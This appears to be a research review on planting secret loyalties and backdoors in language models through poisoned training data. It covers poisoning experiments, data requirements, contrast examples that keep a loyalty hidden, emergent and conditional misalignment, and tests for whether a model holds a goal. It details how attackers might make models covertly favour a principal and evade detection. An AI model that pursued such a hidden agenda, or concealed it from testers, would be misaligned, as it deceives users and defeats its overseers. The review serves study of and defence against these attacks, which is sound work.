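An attacker who can't foresee every situation could plant a goal instead of a response, and rely on the model to work out how to serve that goal in each new situation. In February 2026 Joe Kwon, a researcher at Guidelight AI Standards, argued that teaching a goal through examples may take a large amount of varied data, which would be a practical obstacle to the most dangerous attacks. In the closest experiment so far, researchers planted a loyalty to a politician. They used far more data than a fixed trigger needs, but did not find out how much of that data was necessary.

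### The argument step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a company's assistant to secretly favour Brindle, an invented soup maker. Planting a response might mean teaching the assistant to mention Brindle in every soup recipe. Planting a goal would mean teaching it to advance Brindle's interests. The assistant might then steer a shopper towards Brindle's tins, order more of them than the warehouse needs, or play down a complaint about Brindle in a summary, even though the attacker gave it no examples of doing these things.

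Kwon's first premise is that planting a goal demands much more of the model than planting a response. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a secretly loyal model must represent the principal and the principal's interests, notice chances to advance them, judge whether acting is worth the risk of detection, and choose a suitable action. A model with a simple backdoor does none of this, because the attacker has chosen the trigger and the action. An openly loyal agent must meet some of the same demands. *Loyal Agents* (2026), on training agents to protect the people they represent, says such an agent must judge whose interests it represents and who has the authority to see which information.

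The second premise is that (context, output) pairs teach a model particular outputs for particular contexts, but don't include the goal behind those outputs. For example, a recipe that mentions Brindle fits the goal of helping Brindle, but it fits "mention Brindle in recipes" and "recommend tinned soup" equally well.

The third premise is that how far the behaviour carries over to new situations depends on how varied the poisoned examples are. If they cover only a few kinds of situation, the model can learn a narrow pattern for each, and these patterns will fail elsewhere. Kwon expects that with enough variety, narrow patterns stop working and training pushes the model towards something more general that works like a goal.

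Finally, the attacker can't list the situations in which they will want the model to act, so they must supply examples varied enough for the model to generalise beyond them. Kwon leaves open how many examples that would take, and whether it can be done at all for something as complex as a secret loyalty.

The first premise is hard to dispute, at least for the broadest loyalties. The second accurately describes what a pair contains, but models sometimes learn more than that, as when a habit of mentioning goblins spread from one system prompt to many. The string-replacement experiments support the third premise, but varied examples can still fit more than one general rule. Examples from shops, warehouses and law firms would rule out "mention Brindle in recipes", but they might all fit "favour the larger company". The final step requires only that the examples make the goal a better fit than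 rival rules, not that they cover every situation. The number needed depends heavily on what the model already knows.

### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) places planted loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth ranges from acting only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, to continuously looking for opportunities to act. Action breadth ranges from one action the attacker specified to whatever the model judges would best serve the principal. The Brindle attack could fall at either end of each axis.

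| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fixes the trigger | After "copper umbrella", the assistant recommends Brindle soup | After "copper umbrella", it does whatever would help Brindle most |
| The model judges when to act | It recommends Brindle soup whenever it thinks the user might buy some | It looks for chances to help Brindle in every task and decides how to use them |

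A password solves only part of the attacker's problem. The model no longer has to recognise an opportunity, but if it is to choose its own actions, it still has to work out what would help the principal in a situation the attacker never saw. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that once a password has activated a loyalty, it involves the same kind of reasoning as a loyalty without a password.

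The line between a response and a goal isn't sharp. The same essay acknowledges that a model could write out a goal as text and then carry it out, which looks partly like a learned response and partly like reasoning.

Most of the backdoors described so far, including the gibberish, the German replies and the hidden tool call, are narrow in both activation and action, or nearly so. Lamerton and Roger's politician loyalty is broader in activation, since it depends on what the user believes and wants. Its action is still largely fixed in advance, because the model encourages the user towards an extreme act and doesn't look for other ways to help the politician.

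*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* (2026) reports that further training made the smallest model spread its behaviour more evenly over five kinds of action, raising a measure of evenness from 0.54 to 0.81. Its selectivity also improved. But the researchers defined the five kinds themselves, and the training rewarded variety directly. The model therefore acquired a wider repertoire, but this doesn't show that it could work out what would help the politician. The result also comes from a single small model with a single principal.

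Researchers still treat broad activation and broad action as unexplored. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act or chooses its own actions. In MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description for prospective students, Lamerton and Kwon similarly ask how broad a planted loyalty's activation and action can be.

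### A fixed trigger and a loyalty in the same model

In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger reported the experiment that comes closest to measuring the difference in data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations and got the success rate of about 70% mentioned earlier.

For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model was also given a fixed-trigger backdoor using the same training set-up. The trigger was an odd sentence in the user's message, and the payload was a short declaration of love for the politician. The success rate jumped between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty training file was about 67 times as large as the 896-example set, but the loyalty appeared less reliably.

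Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. Their comparison rules out one alternative explanation, that their training method teaches everything slowly, but it doesn't show that a loyalty needs 67 times as much data.

Their paper says that the loyalty "requires" the full file, but they measured the loyalty only at the end of training. The only learning curve in the paper or its appendices is for the fixed trigger. The loyalty might have climbed steadily until the last conversation, in which case more data would probably have helped. Or it might have reached 70% after 5,000 conversations and then stopped improving, which would mean that most of the file was unnecessary.

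Only about 65% of the 60,237 conversations, or roughly 39,000, demonstrated the loyalty. The rest were contrast examples, about 0.54 for every poisoned one.

Lamerton and Roger trained one more 7-billion-parameter model on the demonstrations alone, without contrast examples. It showed the loyalty in 77% of the test conversations that met the condition, slightly more often than the others, but it also showed the loyalty much more often than they did when the condition was not met.

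| 7-billion-parameter model | Loyalty appears when it should | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With contrast examples | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Demonstrations only | 77% | 78% | 81% |

The contrast examples therefore did not measurably increase how often the loyalty appeared, but the attacker would need them to keep it hidden and to tie it to the right politician. The model trained on demonstrations alone encouraged users who favoured one similar politician in 9 of 17 conversations, and users who favoured a more distant one in none of 11. It seems to have learned a loyalty to a type of politician, much as the ToxScreen backdoor for Joe Biden also responded to other prominent American politicians. The language model that labelled the replies made some mistakes here, and Lamerton and Roger estimate that the true principal selectivity may be closer to 87%.

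The fixed-trigger backdoor also took longer to become selective than to become reliable. After about 1,000 examples, it produced its payload on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and that rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples. It would be fairer to compare how much training each behaviour had received by the time it reliably appeared only under its condition. On that basis, the loyalty file was about four times as large as the backdoor's training set, rather than 67 times. This figure is rough too, because testing the backdoor on inputs without its trigger sentence is different from testing the loyalty on conversations about the wrong politician, and nobody knows how early the loyalty became selective.

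The two behaviours also differ in ways unrelated to goals. The model had to infer one trigger from the user's views, while the other trigger was a fixed sentence. One payload was harmless, and safety training had taught the model to refuse the other. The difference in payloads may matter little, since Souly and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make Llama answer harmful requests. The difference in triggers could matter more, given the evidence that some inferred or multi-part triggers take thousands of examples to learn.

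Another set of planted behaviours suggests that 60,237 is well above the minimum for some loyalties. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret loyalty in geopolitics. For one version of each, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Later training to teach the models not to confess included some further demonstrations. After this training, in scenarios designed to elicit the planted behaviour, each of these models showed it more often than the original model did.

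This loyalty may have been weaker in smaller models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used versions of a 14-billion-parameter model that Sheshadri and colleagues had made. They kept seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough, and none of the seven had the secret loyalty. Three thousand demonstrations can apparently produce a measurable loyalty in a large model, but they don't guarantee a strong one in a smaller model.

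### Volume was not the main shortage

Kwon's claim is about variety, but neither of these experiments changed how varied the data was. Lamerton and Roger used different user traits, writing styles and ways for a conversation to escalate, which could be counted as thousands of contexts, or as only one, since every demonstration was a political conversation with a user who held extreme views. A smaller but more varied file might have worked better.

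The loyalty appeared less often as the tests moved further from the training data. In an earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger reported results for conversations held out from the training material. The table compares these with the two harder tests described earlier, one using conversations from a new source and the other using free-form conversations steered by an automated auditor.

| Model | Same source as training | New source | Free conversations (20 each) |
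|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 93% | 69.5% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 87% | 70% | 40% |
| 7 billion, demonstrations only | 91% | 77% | 70% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | – | 61.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | – | 64.5% | 15% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | – | 55.5% | 0% |

These columns are not exactly comparable, because a language model labelled the conversations in the first two and people labelled those in the third. The smallest model's 40% is also weak evidence about loyalty, since the same model scored 70% before any poisoning. Its score may have fallen because the contrast examples taught it to refuse.

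Even so, judging by the first column, the models seem to have mostly learned the behaviour from the file. If they had only needed more examples of the same kind, they should also have struggled with conversations from the training source. Their larger problem was carrying the behaviour over to new conversations, as Kwon describes, even though the free conversations still involved the same politician, kind of user and kind of help.

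The diluted models, which had trained on a much larger amount of ordinary conversation, did almost as well as the undiluted ones on conversations from the new source. But in free conversations at this level of auditor knowledge, their loyalty appeared in only 3 of 60 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 for the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model. (Lamerton and Roger summarise the diluted results as 0–3%, but that figure also covers conversations in which the auditor knew less.) This gap is too large to be chance. Clean data may have little effect on a fixed trigger but still narrow a more complicated behaviour, in a way that a test on prepared conversations would miss. With only 20 conversations per model, though, this is just a possibility to investigate further.

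Lamerton and Roger suggest that results in free conversations may have been weak because the models were too small to generalise, the synthetic data was not good enough, or the contrast examples suppressed the loyalty. Size made no visible difference between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, although the largest model's loyal replies were more clearly tied to the right politician. The evidence for the third explanation comes mainly from the model trained without contrast examples, which showed the loyalty in 14 of 20 free conversations, compared with 10 of 20 for the model trained with them. That difference could easily be chance.

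### What the model already knows

Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, objected to Kwon's argument that the model has to learn who the principal is and what would advance the principal's interests. Dearnaley replied that a large model has already learned this. If a prompt tells a model that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act when a message mentions bluebells unexpectedly, the model needs no extra training data to play the part. It has already learned what the party is, roughly what the party wants, how a secretly loyal person behaves and when a mention of bluebells would be unexpected.

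Dearnaley conceded that an invented trade union would be harder, because the model would have to guess what the union wanted. For well-known principals, though, Dearnaley saw the attack as a conditional change of persona. He cited experiments in which a small amount of harmless-looking data made a model adopt a historical figure's persona when triggered.

Kwon accepted part of the objection, agreeing that the word "learn" had been imprecise and that the model represents the principal mostly by using knowledge it already has. But a model can know how a loyal agent would act without being disposed to act that way. Kwon's example was a model trained on conversations in which users say they want to help the party and the model gives them unusually frank advice. It is uncertain whether the same model would act for the party when writing code for an American military drone programme. Kwon also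 regarded playing a known character as quite different from reasoning strategically about how to advance someone's interests.

In a follow-up, Dearnaley argued that models have learned about the disposition too, because their pretraining text is full of advertisers, influencers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push an agenda while trying to hide it. Dearnaley suspected that a model that can imitate these people would need only a little fine-tuning to link a cue to that behaviour, and said the best way to find out would be to train one.

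The bluebell prompt shows that a model can act loyally, but not how easily an attacker could train it to do so with poisoned pairs. A prompt names the principal, states the goal and is in the model's context each time it answers. The pairs Kwon has in mind contain only the actions, and the model has to infer the goal from them. Kwon notes that an attacker who could alter a model's standing instructions might avoid the data problem, but that would be a different kind of attack.

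A real case partly supports Dearnaley. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, the model's knowledge about a person led it to defer to him, without anyone demonstrating that habit. But the habit was narrow, and fell far short of searching for ways to advance Musk's interests.

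*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) goes further than Dearnaley's comment, arguing that models either already understand a principal's goals well enough or soon will. It also argues that there is little evidence that loyalties will generalise in unintended ways, citing two experiments in which planted loyalties did not spread to unrelated behaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the selective models had contrast examples, and the model without them extended its loyalty to similar politicians. The other experiment instilled only a fondness for a country. Neither tested whether a model would pursue a principal's interests in an unfamiliar kind of task. A loyalty can also fail to appear when the attacker wants it, as often happened in the free conversations.

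### How prior knowledge and variety combine

A simple calculation shows what Kwon and Dearnaley disagree about. Suppose that before training, all the rival explanations of the poisoned examples together are W times as natural for the model as the intended goal. Each new context rules out some of the rivals and leaves a share r of their combined weight. After C contexts the rivals weigh W × r^C, so they fall level with the goal when

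C = ln W / ln(1/r)

More examples from a context the model has already seen leave the rivals where they were, so only C matters here.

| Head start of the rivals (W) | Contexts needed if each rules out half | Contexts needed if each rules out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 688 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,375 |

Real training does not follow this calculation so neatly, and nobody has measured W or r for a secret loyalty. But the calculation separates two questions that the exchange conflates. Dearnaley argues that W is small for a familiar principal. If W is below 1, the goal is already the most natural explanation, and the model might adopt it from examples in a single context. If W is above 1, the number of contexts needed depends on its logarithm, so cutting W from a million to a thousand only halves that number.

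How much each new context differs from the last matters far more than the number of contexts. Another recipe that mentions Brindle eliminates almost none of the other rules the model could learn, while a warehouse order that favours Brindle eliminates every rule that applies only to recipes. An attacker with well-chosen contexts might need only a few dozen examples. An attacker whose examples all share a theme might need hundreds of contexts, or might never succeed, because some unintended rules will fit every example the attacker thinks to write.

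### Four tests for a goal

A model that favours its principal in every test may still have learned a collection of responses rather than a goal. Kwon proposes four ways to tell which it has learned. These were meant for a different kind of poisoned data, which includes written reasoning, but they apply to any planted loyalty.

The first is to try new task domains. If the attacker demonstrated the loyalty in coding tasks, a tester would look for it when the model drafts emails or helps with research. The second is to offer new kinds of opportunity to act on the loyalty. If the examples only showed the assistant recommending Brindle's products, a tester might ask it to schedule inspections of soup factories, where it could favour Brindle in a way the examples never showed, by giving the company more notice than its competitors.

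Lamerton and Roger's tests included neither of these. Even the automated auditor, which could steer its conversations, stayed with politically disillusioned users who wanted to help the same politician. The 70% and 40–50% rates therefore measure how far the loyalty carried over within one kind of opportunity.

Kwon's third test, unlike a test of principal selectivity, deliberately switches the model's principal from Brindle to another company and checks whether the ways of helping it learned for Brindle carry over. The switch should need little new data if the model has learned a general way of serving someone's interests, but if it has instead learned facts and phrases about Brindle, it will have to learn to help the new company from scratch.

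Kwon considers restraint the most revealing test. Suppose a journalist asks the assistant to help investigate secret advertising by soup companies. A model that has learned to mention Brindle will do so, and may expose the scheme. A model that pursues Brindle's interests should realise that praising the company would harm it, and leave the praise out.

Restraint, like selectivity, proves little by itself, because an unpoisoned model would also leave Brindle out. The tester needs pairs of similar situations in which acting would help the principal in one but not the other, and a loyal model should act only where it helps. The reason for restraint should also be absent from the training data, because otherwise the model could pass by repeating what contrast examples taught it.

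In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the model trained only on demonstrations encouraged extreme users in 39% of conversations where those users wanted to act against the politician it was meant to help. A model with the goal of helping that politician would not do this. Lamerton and Roger conclude that it had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whichever side the content was on. The models trained with contrast examples rarely made this mistake, but those examples taught them to refuse unless acting would benefit the politician, so this isn't evidence that they had that goal either.

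2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a small undated software project, attempts a more direct measurement. It gives a model a series of choices and measures how strongly the model leans towards the option that favours its principal. Leaving out a further term, the lean is

lean = α + β × (what is at stake for the principal)

A model that merely likes its principal leans toward it by the same amount however much is at stake (a positive α). If the principal's interests are a reason for the model to act, the model should also lean further when more is at stake (a positive β). In two small models with planted loyalties to invented principals, 2vane found liking but no sign that the principal's interests were a reason to act. This may be because the models were taught so little, since their training data differed from that of the unpoisoned comparison models by only about 120 tokens of answers. The result does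 show that a model can consistently favour a principal without anything that works like a goal.

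## When narrow examples produce broad behaviour

If Kwon's argument is right, examples from one kind of task will mostly teach a model what to do in that task. But since 2025, researchers have found cases where training a model on a single narrow task also changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations. These results are the best evidence against a data bottleneck, because the broad behaviour came from data with very little context diversity.

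### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests. In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and didn't warn the user about it. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

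How often the misbehaviour appears depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 pre-registered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread. The rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

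Two comparison datasets help explain what the model learned. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model misbehave on the ordinary test questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code causes broader misbehaviour only when the code implies bad intentions, which it does not when a teacher requests it for a class.

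The 6,000 examples covered many programming problems but only one kind of task, so context diversity (C) was close to 1 under the definition that matters for unforeseen situations.

### Characters from harmless facts

In December 2025 Betley and another group of colleagues described similar effects, which they called weird generalisation, from data that contained nothing harmful. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces their summary. A model trained to give outdated names for birds behaved as if it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Clarke and colleagues later adapted this experiment for users named Michael.

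Another dataset held 90 facts about tastes and life history that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact was harmless and fitted many other people, but the trained model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In the version mentioned earlier, ordinary examples confined the persona to prompts containing a trigger, which was an unusual formatting instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated this version on GPT-4.1, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to triggered prompts, and about 11% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned.

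The variety of facts mattered here, not the variety of situations. Suppose each fact fits a third of all the people a model knows about, independently of the others. Repeating one fact 90 times still leaves a third of them as candidates, while 20 different facts are enough to single out one person among 3.5 billion. The attacker needs enough different facts to identify a character, but can put them all in the same kind of short question. The model then infers how that character would behave in other situations.

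The same researchers also built what they call an inductive backdoor, where the model infers both the trigger and the payload. They trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a killer robot from a film series, has in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals he has there. It linked the year to those goals using what it already knew about the films. But the researchers chose the story with that year in mind, so they had foreseen this context.

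People find such effects hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets that each made one of eight behaviours more common. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data predicted the effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How a few examples select a character

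A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of speaker and how each behaves across many topics, because knowing what sort of person is writing helps predict the next word. Fine-tuning on old bird names can then reduce the training error either by teaching the model a special rule about birds or by shifting its estimate of who is speaking. A commenter on Schneier on Security noted that GPT-4.1 was probably trained on many texts by 19th-century authors, and none by people who sound Victorian only when naming birds. If the shift in speaker is the easier change, training produces it, and the model's behaviour changes on every topic.

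For a familiar character, this would make W, the initial advantage of the rival explanations, less than 1 in the earlier calculation, so a single context could be enough.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before harmful training begins. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary open chat model, process the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference between the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in the two cases gave a small set of directions. Nadaf extracted these directions separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, and the four domains largely shared them.

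Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout training reduced that share to zero, while removing randomly chosen directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the narrow training used something already present in the model, but weaker evidence that it came from pretraining, because Nadaf extracted the directions from a model already trained as an assistant. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have prevented the harmful learning altogether instead of just keeping it narrow.

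Experiments without training support the same conclusion. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that example answers in the prompt could evoke personas in three open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Because the parameters never changed, the models must already have been able to play these characters. But the method failed with the bird names, so that effect may depend on something that training adds.

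Researchers still disagree about why narrow examples produce broad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a hidden bad persona, the model responds to the intentions or context that the data implies, or the broad behaviour comes from properties of the training process.

### Fewer examples and more domains

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much misalignment remains when a model is trained on fewer distinct examples. They mostly used OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and trained it on up to 5,900 examples of bad advice from one field, such as careers. They then asked it 44 questions, many of them unrelated to that field, and sampled ten answers to each. With the full career dataset, about 45% of the answers were misaligned.

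A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced about the same rate. One per cent, or 59 examples, was not enough. This may be partly because the model had too little training, since 59 examples in batches of 16 give only about four updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, but the least influential 1% barely raised it.

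A few hundred distinct examples from one field can produce broad misbehaviour, about as many as a fixed trigger needs. The misalignment rate also ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples the researchers used. They identified the influential examples by analysing a model that had already become misaligned, and the ranking carried over only partly to other models, so an outside attacker could not rely on it.

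Nadaf came closer to testing context diversity by keeping the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and varying how many domains it covered. Models trained on a single domain gave misaligned answers 15.4% of the time on average, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on all four. That difference could be due to chance, and one mixture of only two domains, code and finance, reached 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned answers, showed a reliable increase with four domains, but the increase was smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance. A single domain is therefore enough to produce emergent misalignment, and adding more domains may strengthen it.

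### Which models and datasets show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Misalignment increased in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest tested, showed an increase in both training runs.

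Schreiber and Goldstein got very different results when they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, with all 12 open models becoming more misaligned on the same test. They attribute the difference to the subject matter, since medical advice is much closer than code to questions about safety and harm. Both datasets affected larger models more. Training on bad advice also made smaller models clearly misaligned in separate experiments by Nadaf and by Paulo and colleagues. When Nadaf used code instead, misalignment stayed at or below 8%, and code requested for teaching caused at least as much of it as code with hidden flaws.

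Models trained on insecure code usually learned to write it before they began to misbehave more broadly. In one run, after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code but was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A developer who trains briefly on poisoned data might therefore get the narrow behaviour without the broad one.

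Early stopping did not help with medical advice, where misalignment appeared while the model was still learning the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that misalignment generally rose as a model trained on risky financial advice fitted its training data better. No learning-rate schedule they tried produced a well-fitted model that was clearly less misaligned.

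Misalignment rates also depend on the type of task in the harmful examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the rate for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from about 15% when the examples were summaries to 47% when they were tutoring. Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but much of this recovery came from a difference in answer length.

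Weird generalisation also seems fragile. *Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (Miriam Wanner and colleagues, 2026) found that simple measures, such as giving the model more context in its prompts, reduce the effect, according to a summary by the research aggregator PulseAugur.

Earlier training can change how broadly a model applies behaviour it learns later. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then trained it under the playful prompt to praise users' solutions before checking them. After both steps, the model confirmed wrong answers 5.6 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than under other prompts, compared with 26 points without the first step. The habit was therefore much less specific to the context in which the model learned it.

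### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts. Before any harmful training, they recorded the activations each prompt produced and measured how far they were from the average activations for the training prompts. After training, another language model scored how harmful each answer was.

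The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. The original models showed almost no correlation. The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable any single answer is, because Li and colleagues first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, then reported the correlation at whichever layer of each model gave the strongest result.

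They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, which reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply learned that it was a bad character, the format of the evidence should have mattered less.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they instructed ordinary models to be evil, harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance from the training data. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

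This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding of shared directions, but the two results came from different methods. Both could be partly right if the model has some common structure for bad behaviour and a prompt's similarity to the training data affects how strongly that structure influences the output.

A backdoor works gradually less well as situations differ more from the poisoned examples, rather than failing everywhere the attacker did not plan for. Behaviour learned from career advice may carry over well to questions about relationships but poorly to a warehouse stock list. The situations the attacker did not foresee are likely to include many of those least like the examples.

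Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a formula for how behaviour carries over from one domain to another. They trained five models to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers in one domain and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and elsewhere. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

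Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains but were roughly the same across models. The table uses invented values, α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, to show what such a relationship implies.

| Rate in the training domain | Predicted rate in the new domain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 70% |

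Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the same line. More examples from one domain can therefore raise the rate in a new domain, but mainly by strengthening the behaviour in the original one. Once the behaviour in the original domain is near its maximum, more examples add little. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether training on several domains would shift the line.

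Flattery carried over almost completely, at about the same rate in every domain, while unsafe advice carried over less. The lines also predicted flattery better than unsafe advice in models left out of the calculation. But all the new domains, including cooking, home repair and social advice, involved people asking for advice. An agent placing orders in a warehouse would be a much harder test.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

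An attacker who wants to avoid detection has little use for a model that praises dictators in casual conversation. Dubiński and colleagues found that common ways of reducing emergent misalignment can leave it in place but confine it to prompts that resemble the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers were not limited to poisonous recipes, so the behaviour was broad even though its trigger was narrow.

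They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue here was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which could accompany any question. In a third experiment, they trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The table also includes insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which earlier tests had suggested was safe to train on.

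| Model and training data | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then helpful conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |
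| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Even a model whose training data was 90% insecure code looked almost normal without the cue. The helpful conversations therefore had much the same effect as the contrast examples in a deliberate backdoor. Adding the helpful conversations afterwards instead left little misbehaviour, even with the cue.

Another common remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the 90 Hitler facts, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In most runs, the Hitler persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. It returned almost every time with the training instruction, and at substantial rates even with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

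With narrow data, an attacker can use conditional misalignment to produce broad and partly concealed misbehaviour, but has little control over it. Whatever distinguishes the poisoned examples becomes the cue, and related or even opposite phrases can also trigger the behaviour. The behaviour is least likely to appear in contexts that don't resemble the training data, where the attacker most needs the model to generalise.

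### From bad character to chosen principal

Most of the broad behaviours in these experiments require little judgement about the situation. Flattery is much the same in any conversation, and there are many ways to give a harmful answer. A model that praises Nazis in one conversation and recommends dangerous medicine in another misbehaves broadly but does not advance any particular actor's interests. An attacker who wanted the assistant to favour Brindle, the soup maker, would gain nothing from most of this behaviour and might lose the chance to act if someone noticed it.

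The tests are also easier than what a secretly loyal model would have to do. They mostly sample single answers to short questions or unfinished sentences, and a language model judges how harmful each answer is. Few of them test whether the model can notice an opportunity in the middle of a long task, choose an effective action, or hold back when acting would expose it. Of Kwon's four tests for a goal, these experiments mainly address the first, whether the behaviour appears in new kinds of task. The Terminator experiment comes closest to addressing the other three because the model took on a film character's goals, but adopting goals is much easier than pursuing them competently over many steps.

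The partial rates are a smaller obstacle. A behaviour that appears in 6% of answers could still do harm in an agent that handles thousands of tasks, though each failure or clumsy attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the backdoor.

Narrow data can produce broad behaviour when the model already knows the character it is being trained to imitate. The 90 facts worked because the model already knew a great deal about Hitler. Similarly, Dearnaley suggested that if pretraining has given a model a detailed picture of a politician's devoted but discreet supporter, a small set of examples might be enough to make it act like that character. For the owner of a little-known soup company, the attacker would have to supply that knowledge in some other way.

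## Whether descriptions or reasoning traces reduce the need for varied examples

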